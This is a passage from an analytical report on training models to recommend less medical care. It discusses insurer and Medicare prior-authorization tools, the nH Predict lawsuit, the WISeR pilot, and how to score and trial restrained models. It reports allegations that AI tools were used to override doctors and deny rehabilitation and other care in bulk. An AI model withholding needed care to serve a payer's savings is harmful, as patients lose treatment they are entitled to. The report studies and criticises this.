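| Charge for acting | A price for each action | Intensive care records (Cheng and colleagues; Ji and colleagues) |
| Estimate the effect of treating or waiting | Comparable treated and untreated patients, ideally from a trial | Hospital records (Gutman and colleagues); simulations (Nie and colleagues) |
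| Avoid dead-ends | Records of treatments and deaths | Intensive care records (Fatemi and colleagues) |
| Follow written criteria | Rules, and the facts needed to apply them | Patient records (Socrates and colleagues; Michaels and colleagues) |

Written criteria have the strongest support from tests on patients, but that support comes from the MedSafer trial, which used software simpler than a language model. A model that is wrong in more than half of its recommendations to stop a drug could produce a different result.

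The other studies in the table used past records or simulated patients. *Medical world models* (2026), which discusses models that simulate how patients will respond to treatment, calls for prospective validation, or testing on new patients, of any policy derived from them. Ji and colleagues planned to start cautiously with a silent trial, in which their model would run in intensive care and clinicians would comment on its choices. This could reveal recommendations that doctors consider dangerous or pointless, but some doctors would have to follow the model's advice to find out whether patients do as well with fewer tests.

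## Telling justified restraint from withheld care

A hospital that penalizes its model for each treatment it recommends has to decide how large the penalty should be. An insurer can use the same method, and it keeps the money when a patient goes without treatment. The main objection to training models to recommend less is that they may serve the interests of whoever pays for care.

This could happen through the treatment threshold. In the earlier example, treating a sick patient was worth 10 units and the threshold was a 17% chance of being sick. If an insurer added a charge of 5 units to cover its own costs, the threshold would rise to 58%, and patients whose chances fell between those figures would lose a treatment that would help them on average. Some charge may be fair, since money that a public insurer saves on one patient can pay for another's care. But outsiders can't judge a charge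 that the insurer doesn't publish. A model that recommends more care deserves similar suspicion if it belongs to a hospital that is paid for every test.

A doctor who decides against a drug may leave no trace in the hospital's records, but an insurer that refuses a request creates a dated record. Refusing is therefore an action for the insurer, and a model that copied an insurer that often refuses requests could inherit a bias toward acting that leaves patients under-treated. The insurer also rarely learns whether a refusal was right, because nobody sees what the treatment would have done.

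### The nH Predict lawsuit

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, developed a tool called nH Predict for planning care after a hospital stay. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

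Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, which paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used nH Predict to override doctors and cut off care.

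The complaint also alleges that the company knew patients won about 90% of their appeals against these refusals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. These figures don't support the 90% error rate that people often quote from them. Suppose the insurer refused further care 100,000 times. Patients would appeal 200 of the refusals and win 180. The other 99,800 refusals might be mostly right if only patients with strong cases appealed, or mostly wrong if the patients were too ill to appeal. In principle, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

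A developer who labelled every unchallenged refusal as correct would make the opposite mistake. The insurer would appear to have been right more than 99.8% of the time, and a model trained on those labels would go on refusing.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans are more informative, because people appealed more of the denials. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that people appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. So appeals overturned about a tenth of all denials, and most of the rest were never appealed. Some appeals may have succeeded only because a doctor supplied missing paperwork.

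The most troubling allegation is that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* traces the lawsuit to an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported this instruction. According to Potter, staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projection of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even a perfectly accurate average would not justify applying this rule to each patient, because many patients with a 20-day projection would need longer. And if insurers had ended some of the earlier stays in the database, the projections would partly reflect when insurers had stopped paying.

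UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes these decisions. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker’s, a spokesperson for its Optum division describes nH Predict as a guide that helps families and care providers understand what a patient may need. The spokesperson said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit". An estimate of the usual stay is useful background if clinicians judge each case on those criteria, but it is more than a guide if their jobs depend on matching it.

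The court has not settled which description is right. In February 2025 a federal judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plan's materials had said clinicians would make coverage decisions, which made the company's use of the tool relevant to the contract.

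The plaintiffs also argue that members paid too much for plans that did not deliver the promised reviews. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that this request came too late. Their own request to represent a class of patients is due by 31 December 2026. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Because the surviving claims concern what the company promised, a verdict might not establish how many patients needed more care.

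### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is due to end on 31 December 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model RFA*.

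The pilot covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Emergency care and services that would be risky to delay are exempt. A doctor can treat a patient without seeking approval first, but a contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

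CMS argues that traditional Medicare pays doctors for volume, which can encourage unnecessary treatment, and that the services chosen for WISeR can harm patients who don't need them. CMS has left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. A contractor is supposed to check each request against those rules, not against what an insurer usually refuses, so WISeR has a standard other than past practice.

The contractors' pay is harder to defend. Six technology companies, one for each state, do the reviews, and CMS encourages them to use AI. They receive a share of the savings, so an approval earns them nothing. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for refusing a request starts from Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, the contractor's percentage and an adjustment for quality. Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the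 cost of their reviews instead, as Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

CMS has added several safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and can discuss it with a reviewing clinician.
- A contractor gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and loses it if the refusal is overturned.
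- CMS audits decisions and can cut a contractor's pay, or end its contract, for inaccurate or late ones.

The value of the repayment rule depends on how often people challenge refusals. If they challenged 12% of refusals and won 80% of those challenges, as in Medicare Advantage in 2023, the contractor would keep its payment for about 90% of its refusals (1 − 0.12 × 0.8). People may challenge more refusals under WISeR, because resubmitting a request is easier than appealing. The audits can also catch errors that nobody challenges, but they check whether a decision fits Medicare's rules, not how the patient fared.

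A clinician's approval is a useful check only if the clinician has time to read the case. In a separate lawsuit that Potter describes, plaintiffs allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

WISeR had a poor start. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old, though the company was supposed to decide within three. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at the Washington contractor. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) concludes from about 1,000 pages of government records that the programme led to widespread delays and denials, and to reports of harm to patients. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued to get the records.

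Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona contractor blamed technical problems during a rushed start. As Hanson points out, CMS's letters to the companies don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals aren't neutral, because they lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, but the letters make their reports of long delays easy to believe.

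The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes how Neprash, Barnett and colleagues compared the six states with the rest of the country, using health records from two years before the launch and six months after it. Use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which is good evidence that the approval requirement caused the drop.

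| Service | Drop in first quarter | Drop in second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | 21% | 9% |
| Other targeted services | 21% | 18% |

Delay alone could account for the first quarter's drop. If approval added 2.7 weeks to every patient's wait, the quarter would lose 2.7 of its 13 weeks of injections, or 21%, even if everyone eventually got one. The second quarter would then show no drop unless waits kept growing. The drops that remained in the second quarter suggest that some patients went without injections, at least until July.

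Neprash and colleagues could not determine whether those patients needed the treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, argues that requiring approval for elective procedures with no clear evidence of benefit can save money and protect patients from side effects, though he acknowledges that it causes friction. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, argues that WISeR delays critical care instead of reducing waste. The *JAMA* results are compatible with either view.

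The Senate voted along party lines in July against ending the programme, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December, and Congress could use the next one to end the programme.

### Who goes without

A 15% drop in injections could be spread evenly or fall mostly on people who are bad at dealing with paperwork. The WISeR averages don't show which. Earlier evidence gives some reason to worry. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of emergency departments, the shifts that tested the fewest patients cut tests for high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones. The small language models that Maslenkova and colleagues trained also erred in different directions for different groups of patients.

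Appeals can create a gap even if the original decisions treat everyone alike. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses care to 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 30% appeal because they have relatives who can help with the forms. In the second, 5% appeal. If 80% of appeals succeed, 24 people in the first group get their care and four in the second. A developer who relied on successful appeals to identify the insurer's mistakes would find six times as many in the first group. A model retrained on those corrections might then approve more care only for people like those in the first group.

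### Scoring both kinds of error

A test of restraint should define errors by what happens to the patient. By that definition, refusing care that a patient should have is an error of omission, even though the insurer takes an action by refusing. Recommending or approving needless care is an error of commission. NOHARM found that most severe errors were omissions, which is why a developer should count the two kinds separately.

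A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish justified restraint from withheld care. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, trained models to look up Medicare's coverage rules and decide whether to approve, refuse or ask for more information. The requests were artificial, and the rules determined the right answers, so the models could not learn an insurer's habit of refusing. The best models were right on 92% of 200 test requests, but they lost one point for every wrong decision, whether they approved needless care or refused necessary care.

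About 38% of all the requests deserved approval, which would be about 75 of the 200. If all 16 mistakes were failures to approve those requests, about one in five patients who qualified would have missed out or had to wait. The mistakes could instead all have been approvals of requests that didn't qualify. Accuracy would be 92% in both cases, but the insurer's costs and the patients' health would be very different.

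Counting the total amount of care is no better. Suppose doctors treated 400 of 1,000 patients, and good evidence shows that 200 of the 1,000 needed treatment. Two models each recommend treating only 200. Each needless treatment does 2 units of harm, and each missed treatment that was needed does 10.

| | Doctors | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Needed treatment and got it | 190 | 160 | 100 |
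| Errors of commission | 210 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors of omission | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Total harm | 520 | 480 | 1,200 |

Both models halve the amount of treatment, and a payer would save about the same with either. Model A does slightly less harm than the doctors, while model B does more than twice as much.

Model A's lead over the doctors depends on the weights. If needless treatment did 1 unit of harm instead of 2, total harm would be 310 for the doctors and 440 for model A, so its restraint would no longer be justified. Someone who doesn't gain from the savings should therefore set the weights before the test and report money saved separately from harm to patients.

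Model A could also be unfair. Suppose half the patients speak the doctors' language well and half don't, and 100 people in each half need treatment. Its 40 omissions might be split evenly, or 5 might fall on the fluent patients and 35 on the others. Total harm would be 480 either way, but with the uneven split, the less fluent patients who needed treatment would be seven times as likely to miss it as the fluent ones. The developer should publish both error rates for each group.

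The hardest part is deciding who needed treatment. Withdrawal trials provide the best evidence where they exist. Otherwise, doctors could rate each recommendation without knowing whether a model or a colleague made it, though their ratings may reflect their profession's habits. A language model would be a poor substitute, since Atkinson's automated judge seemed to respond largely to how well an explanation read. An insurer's coverage rules are at least public, but a model can follow them and still withhold useful care if they are too strict.

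### Testing a restrained model on patients

Suppose a health system has trained a model to recommend fewer long-term drugs and routine tests for people over 75. After a silent trial like the one Ji and colleagues planned, the health system could randomly assign half its clinics to use this model and the other half to use the same model without the extra training, which would isolate the effect of restraint. Randomising whole clinics would work better than randomising individual patients, because a doctor who sees the model's advice about one patient may treat the next one differently.

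The main outcome could be death or an emergency hospital admission within a year. Diagnoses would be a bad choice, because clinics that order fewer tests will find less disease even if their patients are just as ill. Staff who don't know which model a clinic used should classify the admissions. Researchers would also track falls, symptoms, quality of life and late diagnoses of serious illness.

The trial would be a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance. If 20% of patients normally die or have an emergency admission, they might accept an increase of at most 2 percentage points. For a 90% chance of ruling out anything worse when the models are equally safe, each group needs about

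2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.02² ≈ 8,400 patients.

Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With 200 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.005 between them, the required sample roughly doubles, to about 16,800 patients in 84 clinics for each group. Halving the margin to 1 point would require four times as many patients.

A trial like this can make restraint look safe because doctors ignored the restrained model and gave their patients the usual care. The researchers should therefore require evidence both that patients in the restrained group received less care and that their outcomes were no worse, within the margin.

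Even then, the average could hide harm. If the models give different advice for only 10% of patients, and restraint raises the risk for those patients by 10 percentage points, the overall risk rises by 1 point. The researchers could run both models in the background for every patient, then compare outcomes between the two trial groups among patients for whom the advice differed. They should also report results for frail patients and other subgroups that might fare worse, though results from a subgroup with a quarter of the trial's patients could rule out only increases of about 4 points or more.

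Doctors would check patients about four weeks after stopping a drug, and an independent board could halt the trial, as happened in the Dutch study of people with dementia. The main results would come after a year. The researchers should keep counting deaths and admissions for several more years, because some drugs prevent illness only slowly.

An insurer could run a simpler test. It could approve a random half of the requests its reviewers were about to refuse, then follow all the patients. For steroid injections, it might compare the two groups' pain and mobility after three months and after a year. Patients would know whether they had received the injection, which could affect how they rated their pain. But the comparison would provide direct evidence on whether the people who went without needed the treatment, which the first WISeR study could not determine.
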